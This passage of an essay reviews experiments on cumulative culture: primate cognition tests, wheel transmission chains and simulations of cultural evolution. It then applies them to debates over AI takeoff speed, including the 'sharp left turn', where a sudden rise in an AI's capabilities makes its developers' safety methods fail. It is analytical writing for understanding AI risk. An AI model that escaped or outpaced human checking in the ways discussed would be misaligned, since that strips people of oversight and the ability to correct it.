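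The children had already absorbed a good deal of culture, so their social scores may partly reflect experience and not inborn talent. They had been talking for about a year and lived among adults who point at things and play hiding games. This matters less for the physical result, because the children only equalled the chimpanzees even with that experience. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler's brain has years of growing to do. A six-year-old would presumably beat any chimpanzee at most of these tasks, and we can't tell from the study how much of that later gain comes from teaching and how much from growth.

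*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that such comparisons confuse the effects of species with those of circumstances. In the studies it reviews, only the apes were caged, and the apes and children also differed in age and in how the researchers had prepared them. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons took the same tests and scored much like the apes. Monkeys may reason about objects as well as chimpanzees do, or the battery may be too coarse to tell them apart. If it is too coarse, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical tasks is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

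In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues studied whether groups could build on what their members discovered. They gave capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Sliding a door opened the first stage, pressing a button let the door slide further, and turning a dial let it slide further still. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin had reached it after 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within the two and a half hours they were given.

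The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help got further. The apes and monkeys did very little of this. The results fit the idea that humans succeed by teaching and copying, but the study measured an association, and the children may also have understood buttons and dials better to begin with. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment with only human participants.

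### The wheel

The usual method is the transmission chain, in which people learn from their predecessors' attempts, as the paper-plane students did. Everyone gets the same number of attempts, so if later people do better, the improvement must come from what they inherited, not extra practice. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes early chains by Caldwell and Millen in which later participants built paper planes that flew further and taller towers of spaghetti and modelling clay. Caldwell and Millen reproduced the ratchet effect in a laboratory but didn't test whether the builders knew why their designs worked.

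In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible combinations. The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the starting position of its centre of mass. Moving the weights closer to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Placing them so that the heavy side starts at the top and faces downhill gives the wheel a push at the start, because its centre of mass has further to fall.

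Each chain had five students, and each student had five tries. All but the first student could see the last two settings their predecessor had tried and the resulting speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for those of the next person, so they had a reason to pass on good settings.

On their last try, the first students' wheels in the 14 chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds to cover the track. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel does about 154, so four handovers closed roughly 70% of the gap. The students' understanding did not improve. After their tries, they judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, and the first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth students 4.5.

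Students can improve the wheel without understanding it because they only have to notice which settings did well. If a student moves a weight for a poor reason and the wheel happens to go faster, the next student starts from that setting without learning the reason behind it.

Another 14 chains had the same task, but the students could also write down a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 18 got an irrelevant one, and only six got one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than students with no theory, but they understood the other worse. Those who had read about inertia, for example, mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they never saw what an unbalanced wheel could do.

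The students did have some useful intuition, though. Even without a theory, they answered the questions better than chance, and they often put the heavy side up and facing downhill, where it should be. Derex's team thought this intuition had sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that technology can improve while people's understanding stays the same, but not that it can improve without any understanding.

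### Two attempts to repeat it

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists in Lyon, were already writing an article in defence of reasoning when the wheel paper came out. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their team criticised the paper's test because one of the three possible answers to each question, "no difference", was always wrong. A student who assumed that all three answers would be right about equally often would have lost a third of the marks.

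The Lyon team built its own wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a group of people who had no experience of the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021), understanding rose along the chains as speed did. The flaw in the original test can explain only part of the difference, because it would have lowered the scores of students both early and late in the chains. It might have made a rise look about a third smaller, but it should not have hidden one completely.

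A Swedish group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment a third time with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They scored the quality of people's written theories as well as their answers to the ten questions. From the first to the fourth person, the theories improved by about 0.4 points per person on a four-point scale, and people with faster wheels tended to write better theories. Scores on the ten questions were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. The researchers concluded that the original test measured the wrong thing, because people had practised building wheels and the test asked them to compare wheels.

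The theories got worse again with the fifth person, who knew that nobody would read them. Högberg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation. The people in the middle of the chain had read their predecessor's theory before writing their own, so their better understanding was partly inherited and can't simply be treated as evidence for individual reasoning over culture.

### Removing the pattern

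All three experiments measured both speed and understanding, so they cannot show whether understanding made the wheels faster. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, a 2026 study by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, instead varied how much there was to understand. They put 450 people into chains of five, with 30 chains for each of three versions of the task.

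In the first version, people set the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In the second, they moved four sliders and saw only how much money they had earned. Each setting paid exactly what it would have paid on the wheel, so there was a pattern to discover, but nobody told them about the wheel. In the third, the computer had shuffled the payments among the settings at random. Reasoning was useless because a good setting gave no clue about where to find another. People could improve only by finding a good setting by luck and passing it on.

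The chains improved in all three versions. A second experiment, with another 450 people, gave the same result. The table shows the average gain in pence from one person to the next. The best possible setting paid 40 pence.

| Version of the task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel on the screen | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Sliders with the wheel's pattern | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Sliders with random payments | 1.29 | 0.97 |

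People did not improve noticeably faster from one generation to the next when there was a pattern, but they did better throughout. Those with sliders earned about 11 pence more per try with a pattern in the first experiment and 4 pence more in the second. At the rate chains improved in the random version, a chain would need eight or nine generations to make up the first difference and about four to make up the second.

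The smaller figure is the better guide, because the first experiment gave people facing the wheel's pattern a head start that had little to do with reasoning. People liked to begin with all four sliders at the same distance from the centre, perhaps just because it looked neat. On the wheel such a setting always rolls, and it paid 22.6 pence on average, against 8.4 for other settings. For the second experiment, the researchers made one weight twice as heavy and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll, which removed the head start.

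Saral and colleagues report that reasoning helps most at the start and that its benefit then fades. They base this on the second experiment, where most of the advantage arose in the first three generations and progress then levelled off. The best settings in that experiment were close to ones at which the wheel would not roll and paid nothing. A rough idea of what worked could help people find the right area, but not avoid the small changes that would stop the wheel from rolling. In the first experiment, settings close to the best ones were safe, and the benefit lasted. Even in the second, the statistical analysis found no reliable decline in the advantage over the five generations, so the fading is a plausible reading of the averages but not yet a firm result.

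People who saw the wheel did not do measurably better than people who moved unexplained sliders. Seeing the wheel led them to start with sensibly unbalanced wheels, but people with the sliders soon found the same region of settings.

Even in the random version, people had to think a little to compare payments and return to the better setting. The computer made this easy by immediately giving an exact score, which a cook preparing bitter cassava never gets. The experiment removed the need to understand causes, but somebody still had to measure results.

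### The case for reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud disagree with the cultural account. In *The elephant in the room* (2019), they argue that social learning speeds up cumulative culture but does not cause it. They accept that nobody is smart enough to acquire all the knowledge needed to live in a given place, but they think everybody can acquire each piece of it through technical reasoning, the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and apply a principle from one case to another. For example, someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can see how to cut a board with a saw. On their view, people can learn many techniques from others, but only if they can reason about those techniques.

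Part of Osiurak and Reynaud's evidence comes from patients who can no longer use familiar tools after an injury to the left side of the brain. These patients usually also struggle with tools they have never seen. If people used familiar tools by recalling memorised movements, losing those memories should not affect their ability to work out how to use a new tool. Osiurak and Reynaud conclude that people use the same reasoning for familiar and new tools. They connect this reasoning with a small region of the left parietal lobe that is active both when people use tools and when they watch somebody else use one. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* extends the finding to people watching toolmaking lessons. The activity suggests that people think about mechanics while they watch, but it doesn't show that they need to do so to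 copy.

They also have evidence from several experiments in which chains of ten people built paper planes or wire towers, each learning from the person before. The learners' scores on a separate test of technical reasoning best predicted how well the chain did, whether people could only watch their predecessor or could also talk to them. Chains have also improved when people saw only the finished objects and had to work out how they were made. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* makes a similar point about baskets, which people with no experience managed to plan and build, presumably by predicting what would hold.

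Reasoning may explain part of what looks like good copying. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people inherited incomplete or degraded information about a physical system, yet both the system and their understanding of it improved along the chain. Someone who knows roughly how a thing works can fill in what was lost. In Henrich's terms, this would reduce the copying loss, so a smaller population could keep a difficult skill if its learners were cleverer.

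Osiurak and Reynaud say that the wheel experiment by Derex's team refuted a theory nobody should hold, that reasoning about a machine means understanding it fully. Six-month-old babies expect any contact with a support to hold an object up, and a few months later they take account of where its weight lies. The early belief is false but useful. Similarly, a student with a crude idea about inertia is reasoning, and that reasoning may be why the wheels got faster.

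That is a fair reply to the claim that reasoning plays no part, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any purposeful behaviour counts as reasoning. The random sliders avoid this problem. People's crude ideas could not have helped them there, yet the chains improved, so reasoning isn't necessary for improvement. Seeing the wheel didn't help people, which also counts against the claim that the important ability is specialised for physical things. But Högberg and colleagues point out that people in such experiments click on a screen and never touch the wheel, and some of their own participants hardly noticed it, so the experiments may give physical intuition little chance to help.

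Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, reply that Osiurak and Reynaud neglect the time and energy a person would need to acquire each skill alone. An earlier experiment of theirs supports both sides. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), they compared how people and simple learning programs performed in a game of making virtual objects. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

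In 2010, the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a broader version of the case for reasoning, in which humans occupy a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals evolve defences over many generations, while people can devise a trap or a poison within one lifetime because they can work out how things behave. Language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability, since know-how is easy to share and worth more to those who can exchange it. In Pinker's account, culture passes on the results of thinking but does not replace it. However, the men of Franklin's expedition had the same reasoning abilities and died. A defender of Pinker could answer that the Inuit techniques must have come from someone's thinking at some point. The random sliders show only that the techniques could have come from luck and selection.

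Ellen Clarke, a philosopher, and Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, reviewed Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* in 2017. They agreed that the products of cumulative culture, more than individual cleverness, explain how humans came to live almost everywhere. But they thought cultural evolutionists now needed to work out the details, and they questioned Henrich's account of the mental processes involved and of how selection among cultural practices works. Heyes argues elsewhere that abilities such as imitation are largely learned from other people. If she is right, comparing individual ability with culture can't cleanly separate their contributions, because some of that ability comes from culture.

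### Culture in other animals

If copying and keeping what works were enough for cumulative culture, other animals that copy should have it too, and some seem to have a little. In 2017, Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. After several replacements, the pairs took more direct routes home than pigeons that flew alone or kept the same partner.

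Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they would not invent themselves. Bumblebees that watched a trained bee learned to open a two-step puzzle box, which untrained colonies had failed to open in up to 24 days. At a sanctuary in Zambia, none of 66 chimpanzees solved a three-step puzzle in three months, but 14 learned to solve it after researchers trained two chimpanzees to demonstrate. These animals could copy a solution they had not found on their own, but because humans supplied it in both experiments, the results don't show that animals can build up such a solution over generations.

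Derex's encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (2026) describes the animal cases as disputed because they usually lack the sustained growth in complexity found in human culture. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. It keeps producing new kinds of things, and new purposes for them, whereas a pigeon's route can only get straighter until it is straight. They argue that people have wrongly looked for the difference in gradual change and faithful transmission, which both occur in other species. For instance, a young leafcutter ant queen takes some of her mother's fungus to start a new garden, and the fungus has changed over many generations.

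This proposal changes what the experiments are evidence for, because finding the best of 20,736 wheels is like the problem pigeons solve, with a fixed goal and a best answer. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may need more demanding abilities, such as setting new goals, combining parts and seeing analogies. If so, copying could refine existing technologies while individual minds produced new ones. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out reusing an old solution for a new purpose and combining elements from different fields.

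### From wheels to science

In the wheel experiment, a chain of five people made 25 tries, about a tenth of one percent of the possible settings, and still came close to the best one because small improvements led towards it. Scientists rarely face such an easy problem. A wheel with fifty weights instead of four would have more possible settings than there are atoms in the Earth. People could still improve it step by step, but they would be unlikely to reach a good design far from anything they had tried. A theory can lead them to such a design because it predicts the results of designs nobody has tried.

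Theory also helps when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has copied a technique can keep succeeding only while the situation stays the same. When the usual material runs out, choosing a replacement often requires knowing why the old one worked.

The students' theories about the wheel did little good, but they are a poor model of scientific theories. One person wrote each theory after five tries, and one other person read it without seeing any rival theories. Scientists test each other's theories and have many more results to test them against. Where such checking is weak, societies keep bad ideas for a long time. *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, by Saral, Singh and colleagues, mentions bloodletting and divination among the costly practices that have no effect on their stated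 purpose. The students got a clear score each time they rolled the wheel, but a healer gets none from seeing a patient recover or die after bloodletting.

Saral and colleagues could find the fastest wheel without a chain because they had equations for its motion, which give the descent time for every setting. In their first experiment, the best setting has the weights at positions 5, 3, 1 and 1. Physicists took generations to develop the mechanics behind those equations, so no student could have invented it in five tries. The equations are shared knowledge, as the settings are, but they are far more useful to a person who can calculate with them. None of the wheel experiments measured how much further a better reasoner would get with the same inherited theory.

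## What the split between humans and chimpanzees suggests about AI

People who expect a fast takeoff often look to evolution for evidence of what a better brain can add. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated five or six million years ago, and the human brain is still much like a chimpanzee's, but three or four times as large. Yet only humans have flown to the moon. They argue that if a modest biological change brought such a large gain in power, a modest improvement to an AI might do the same.

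How sudden the human gain in power looks depends on the timescale. Two million years, roughly the time since *Homo erectus* appeared, is about 0.05% of the history of life. The same share of the seventy years that people have worked on AI is about two weeks. But two million years is also some 80,000 human generations. If a change in the brain produced most of the gain, AI research might repeat it very quickly, because developers redesign their systems far faster than evolution changes brains. If culture produced most of it, the better brain was only a start, and the rest took as long as people needed to invent a great many things and pass them on.

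### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky (2013) gives a detailed version of the evolutionary argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He concludes that most of the difference between early hominids and humans lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain's size had been enough to turn an early hominid into a human, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did.

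Yudkowsky's best evidence is that hominid brains kept growing. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor saving the energy and the brain would shrink. Brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to intelligence did not fall off sharply on the way to humans. Evolution also applied roughly constant pressure for improvement, whereas an AI that improves itself would apply more as it got better. He therefore expects such a system either to get stuck or to improve very rapidly.

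Yudkowsky admits that the fossil record gives him almost no numbers. The growth of the brain also fits the cultural account. If the stock of things to learn was growing, a larger brain would have become more useful with each generation even without any change in how it worked, which could explain why the benefits of bigger brains came to outweigh their drawbacks.

The economist Robin Hanson (2006) had already objected in *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list message about some of Yudkowsky's drafts, that an isolated AI would be unlikely to outpace everyone else. In Hanson's view, knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can share it. A family of animals contributes little to its species compared with what it receives through mating, and a small group of people contributes little compared with what it learns from others. Although combining two ideas in one head is far easier than explaining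 them to somebody else, most innovation comes from ideas that people share. Hanson therefore thought an AI would need an enormous advantage in private thinking to outpace everyone else.

Hanson gave a historical example in blog posts from 2008, later published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people make better computer tools, and he built a team to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. If a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team was a promising candidate. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small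 ones from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed where human brains succeeded because each of his gains fed less strongly into the next. A mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. The difference is real, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights that somebody would still have to find.

Hanson also observes that farming and industry spread their gains more evenly than some earlier innovations had, mainly because information leaked. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind human brains, but people who lived near farmers could take up farming. AI resembles both cases. People could use a drug or a theorem that an AI discovered, but they couldn't copy its improved way of thinking into their own brains. Other AIs perhaps could copy it. An AI's discoveries might therefore spread to everybody,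 while the ability to make such discoveries might spread only among AIs.

### The start-up problem

If learning from others is so valuable, it is puzzling that only one species relies on it so heavily. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* attributes this to a start-up problem. A large brain needs a lot of energy, makes birth harder and matures slowly. A brain that is good at learning from others makes up for these disadvantages only if the others know a lot, which requires them to have such brains already.

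Henrich's explanation, which he acknowledges is quite speculative, is that our ancestors escaped because they came down from the trees. On the ground, their hands were free for tools, and they could more easily find tools others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, where there were more people to copy. In these groups, some males did better by staying with one female than by fighting all the other males. Children then had more known relatives, who could teach them and help feed them while their brains slowly grew.

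Once there was enough to learn, the same dependence became a feedback loop. More know-how favoured brains that were better at learning, and those brains built up more know-how. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated both the problem and the loop in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They started with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, about as long as the human line has been separate from the chimpanzee line.

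1. Each individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn alone or from others, with occasional mutations.
2. Those who learn alone acquire knowledge in proportion to their brain size. Those who learn from others acquire, on average, a fixed fraction of what their teacher knows. This fraction is the copying fidelity.
3. Bigger brains are riskier. An empty brain of size 10 brings a 1% risk of death, one of size 50 a 25% risk and one of size 100 certain death. Knowledge lowers the risk, but nobody can hold more knowledge than their brain has room for.
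4. The survivors reproduce, and those who know more tend to have more children.

The researchers define a population as having cumulative culture if a typical member would have less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the average level of knowledge alone. Under most conditions, the populations never met this definition and relied mainly on individual learning. When everybody started out learning from others, large brains and heavy social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions as long as fidelity was above 0.85. Fidelity had to be close to 1 for this to happen when everybody started out learning alone, which is more realistic.

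The start-up problem appeared even in populations that began with only social learners. Since nobody knew anything worth copying, individual learners quickly took over. Copying became worthwhile again only after they had discovered enough. The simulated species also did best if its ancestors were good at working things out, but not so good that they didn't need each other. So in the cultural account, individual intelligence is a source of the first things worth copying.

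A small difference in fidelity can determine whether a species accumulates knowledge at all. This matters more than the exact thresholds, which deserve little weight. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they chose rules that disfavored social learning, since an individual inclined to copy could miss a second chance to learn. They also held fidelity fixed, although they suspect that evolution would have raised it.

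A calculation by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) makes this less surprising. Suppose that each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time. On average, the first failure comes at the tenth attempt, so the skill passes along a chain of about ten links. If the success rate rises to 95%, the average chain grows to about 20 links. A rise from 50% to 55% lengthens it only from 2 links to about 2.2.

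Longer chains can turn decline into growth. Suppose somebody improves the skill once in every 15 copies, on average. With chains of ten links, people will usually lose the skill before anyone improves it. With chains of 20, someone will usually improve it first, and the next person starts from the better version. In this example, raising the rate of successful copying from 90% to 95% reverses the direction of change without any special change in the learners.

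A reader of Ngo's essay objected that skills differ in difficulty. People might become able to pass on fishing long before house-building, so the number of skills they kept could rise smoothly even if each skill had its own threshold. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive, but thought that accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others. Small gains in accuracy do compound over many steps. A learner who has a 90% chance of copying each of 20 steps correctly gets the whole procedure right 12% of the time. With a 95% chance per step, the learner gets it right 36% of the time.

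So the cultural account contains a sharp threshold of its own. This threshold affects where a species ends up, but getting there can still take a long time. The feedback loop in the simulation works through births and deaths, and the researchers use it to explain about two million years of human evolution.

### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply to the evolutionary argument accepts that the human leap was abrupt but denies that AI will repeat it. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that chimpanzees gain little from designing technology or accumulating culture, so natural selection had done little to improve those abilities. When an ability has been neglected, easy improvements are often still available. Natural selection doesn't favor traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from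 passing on what they know even if their group gains a lot.

AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage, so they should find the easy improvements as they go along, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. A smooth rise could still be fast. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% when he wrote.

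In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano notes that the circumstances were different and then falls back on the assumption that progress is smooth. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn something about minds from evolution regardless of what it was selecting for. Natural selection made brains good at chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and those brains could also build nuclear reactors. He concludes that there must be small changes in design that bring ability in a huge range of subjects at once. He adds that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

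The reactor example is weaker than it looks because people with brains good at making hand axes built a reactor only after thousands of generations had added to what they could learn. Yudkowsky allows for some "cognitive tech" that needed no new brain, but on the cultural account this is most of what happened. The comparison between 95% and 10% has the same problem because it sets one chimpanzee's machinery against all of humanity's achievements. Still, chimpanzees could not learn to build a reactor even if people tried to teach them, so some change in the brain was necessary.

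Yudkowsky grants that the path should look somewhat different if developers aim for general ability. He also doubts that moderately capable AI would show up in economic growth, because regulation and bureaucracy would hold it back. By 2021, for example, people could design a vaccine in a day, and other factors caused the rest of the delay. This objection counts against Christiano's economic test more than against his claim about the technology.

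Ngo examines Christiano's reply by asking why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives a rough probability for each of three explanations being the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social abilities | 40% |
| Culture would be useful to them, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% |
| Culture is too complex for them to acquire | 15% |

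The second explanation fits Christiano's reply best. The other two suggest that culture becomes valuable or possible only after other abilities are in place. If so, even a developer aiming for usefulness might see a jump. In the simulation, copying was not worthwhile for the individual or the group when there was little to copy, which lends some support to the first explanation.

Ngo also gives only a 30% probability that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change. For example, researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. A long oversight like this can make the eventual jump larger, because if an idea works better with more computing power, finding it ten years late means applying it to much bigger machines.

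Developers might also want a system that builds on other people's research but train it instead on tasks that are easy to score, expecting the ability to do research to follow. That ability would then appear as a by-product, much as it did in humans, and it could rise suddenly for the same reason.

Ngo had asked whether simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and gave this a 50% probability. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that such changes obviously existed, since humans evolved. Shah thinks the important difference is what is being selected for, and that even a clumsy search for useful AI should make fairly steady progress in usefulness. His analogy is a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very fast. The improvement is abrupt only because the student had been working on physics. Ngo replied that the same history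 can be described as evolution not selecting for culture or as evolution optimizing poorly for fitness. The choice of description affects the forecast, because developers might also optimize poorly for their goal.

Shah and Ngo agree on an experiment that would settle much of this, although nobody can run it. The experiment is to breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always selecting those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah would expect steady progress, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a leap much like the human one.

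Another reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15% chance that both steps of Christiano's reply hold, and so an 85% chance that the reply fails. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He pointed out that his essay was a reply to a reply to one piece of support for the original claim, and that each step added doubt about whether they were still arguing about the right thing. He also doubts that the two questions are independent, as the multiplication requires. His caution seems right, because the comparison with chimpanzees is a single case and people on both sides already knew the outcome when they chose their explanations.

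### A step that happens only once

Another reason to think AI won't repeat the human leap is that a species can begin accumulating knowledge only once. A species that can do this even a little eventually leaves far behind those that can't, which may stay where they are for millions of years. But humans already have a growing culture, so an AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than we do would be more like a brilliant professor whom anyone could copy than like a human among chimpanzees.

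Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in 2013. He accepts that humans may owe much of their advantage to numbers and communication, and that his own comparison with the chimpanzee brain would then exaggerate what better brains can do. But he replies that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, while AIs could copy a complete skill from one to another, as if thousands of Einsteins could read each other's minds.

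He also gives a reply to this answer, which is that going from no sharing to 1% might help much more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but even perfect sharing might not let a thousand people outdo a hundred million who share a little. Against that, he notes that printing seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing did, which is strange if most of the gain came from the first small amount of sharing.

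History suggests more than one step. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, treat language as the first of several turning points and the storage of information outside the brain as the second. Later improvements in sharing can therefore matter a great deal. But the people who gained new powers at each step could teach their neighbours, so no step separated one group from the rest as completely as humans are separated from chimpanzees.

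### Learning that died with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope tries to explain exactly why the human leap happened. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden rise in an AI's capabilities that makes its developers' safety methods fail.) In most species, nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only the genes carry over, and natural selection changes them slightly in each generation. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned.

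Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The leap was so large because so much learning had previously been lost.

Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training billions of systems, deleting everything they learned and making one tiny change to the design. Developers start each new model from scratch, but use far more computing power than they did for the previous one. If each model used ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together would have used only 11% as much as the newest, so even reusing their training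 perfectly would be a small gain.

The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how one adjustment in a brain compares with one generation of natural selection. A more serious problem is that other animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and a beaver may inherit a dam. If animals already had ways to preserve what they learned, it is odd that evolution did not develop them further, given how large the benefit would have been. Defenders of Pope can reply that these channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver doesn't learn to build a better dam by inheriting one, and an animal that imitates a movement may not learn what it is for.

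One critic of Pope suggests that the decisive change was the start of cultural evolution itself, a second process of variation and selection that ran on human brains and led to such things as fire, symbols and trade. Our ancestors may have been able to learn from each other well enough for a long time and lacked only the right first idea. If repeating one particular phrase gave a large advantage, for example, people could go without it for ages, however well they copied each other, and then gain everything at once. The real story may be nothing like this, but the critic argues that we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to rule it out, and that Pope's conclusion that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution depends on knowing the mechanism.

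AI offers a closer parallel to the wasted learning than Pope allows. His calculation covers the computing power used in training, but AI systems also do a great deal of thinking when people use them, and much of it is lost. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, or help it work one out, and find that it knew nothing about the idea in the next conversation. This is much like an animal dying with its discoveries. Developers can recover some of the lost thinking by saving notes or training later models on good answers. The more they currently lose, the larger the jump would be if they learned to keep it.

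Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible by other routes. AIs could do more and more of the research that improves AI, or gather new data for themselves, for instance by running biological experiments much faster than people do. He compares both to culture, because the results of each round feed the next. But he expects a smaller leap than the one humans made, and thinks people could study the process in existing systems before it became dangerous.

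### When AIs can build up knowledge by themselves

The human start-up problem was that a hominid with a slightly better brain for learning had little to learn. It should not affect AI much, because an AI can start with libraries. On the other side of the debate, the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that even if language or science caused the human leap, neither need be a threshold for AI, because AIs have had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares think the threshold could instead be a mix of several abilities that all have to be good enough at once.

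According to the supplement, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and one unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so this thousandfold increase over four years amounts to about five such steps in a row. The models became much more capable, but none of these steps opened a gap like the one between the two species. A threshold for such a leap could still lie at a larger size or depend on something other than size.

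AI may also need culture less than humans did. Shah has argued that social learning mattered for humans because larger brains put increasing demands on the body and lives are short. The cost of an AI grows roughly in proportion to its size, and it has no fixed lifespan. One system could in principle keep learning for centuries and hold knowledge that a civilisation has to divide among specialists. Shah still expects AIs to learn from others in practice, since that is how they can use what humans already know. This argument removes one reason for thinking that AI must progress as a society, but progress would still require many separate discoveries and experiments.

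The cultural account therefore leaves a different threshold for AI, which is the point where AIs can add to a body of knowledge without people keeping it in order. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so low-fidelity copying, the main obstacle in the simulation, should matter less. Mistakes in the knowledge itself are a greater danger, because an AI may record a false result and others may build on it.

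Such a threshold could be sharp, with a small improvement turning decay into growth. Suppose that in each round of work, AIs add 5% to their useful knowledge but also make mistakes that spoil 6% of it. After 100 rounds without human help, they would have 37% of what they started with. If better checking reduced the damage to 4%, they would have 2.7 times as much as they started with.

Just above the threshold, though, the AIs' knowledge would grow by only 1% per round. Whether anyone would call this a takeoff depends mostly on how long a round lasts. If each round includes a year of laboratory work, the AIs would add less than people do, and the change would be hard to notice. If a round takes a day, as it might in mathematics or software, their knowledge would grow 38-fold in a year. Rounds of human culture could not be this short, because each new learner took years to raise and teach.

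People can also make the transition more gradual by working with AIs that are still below the threshold. Ngo notes that humans can fill in for whatever abilities an AI lacks, whereas an animal has to do everything well enough to survive. If researchers catch the mistakes in the example, the knowledge grows by up to 5% a round, even though it would shrink if the AIs worked alone. As the AIs improved, they would need less checking and eventually none, so progress would speed up gradually. The change would be much more abrupt in a field where people could not or did not help until the AIs could manage alone.

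## Population, ideas and ten thousand years of faster growth

The world's population grew faster and faster for thousands of years, although human brains changed little. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used estimates that put annual growth at less than 0.00073% from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Annual growth reached 2% in the 1960s. The population roughly doubled between 1100 and 1700, and the next three doublings took about 150, 100 and 40 years, the last ending in 1990.

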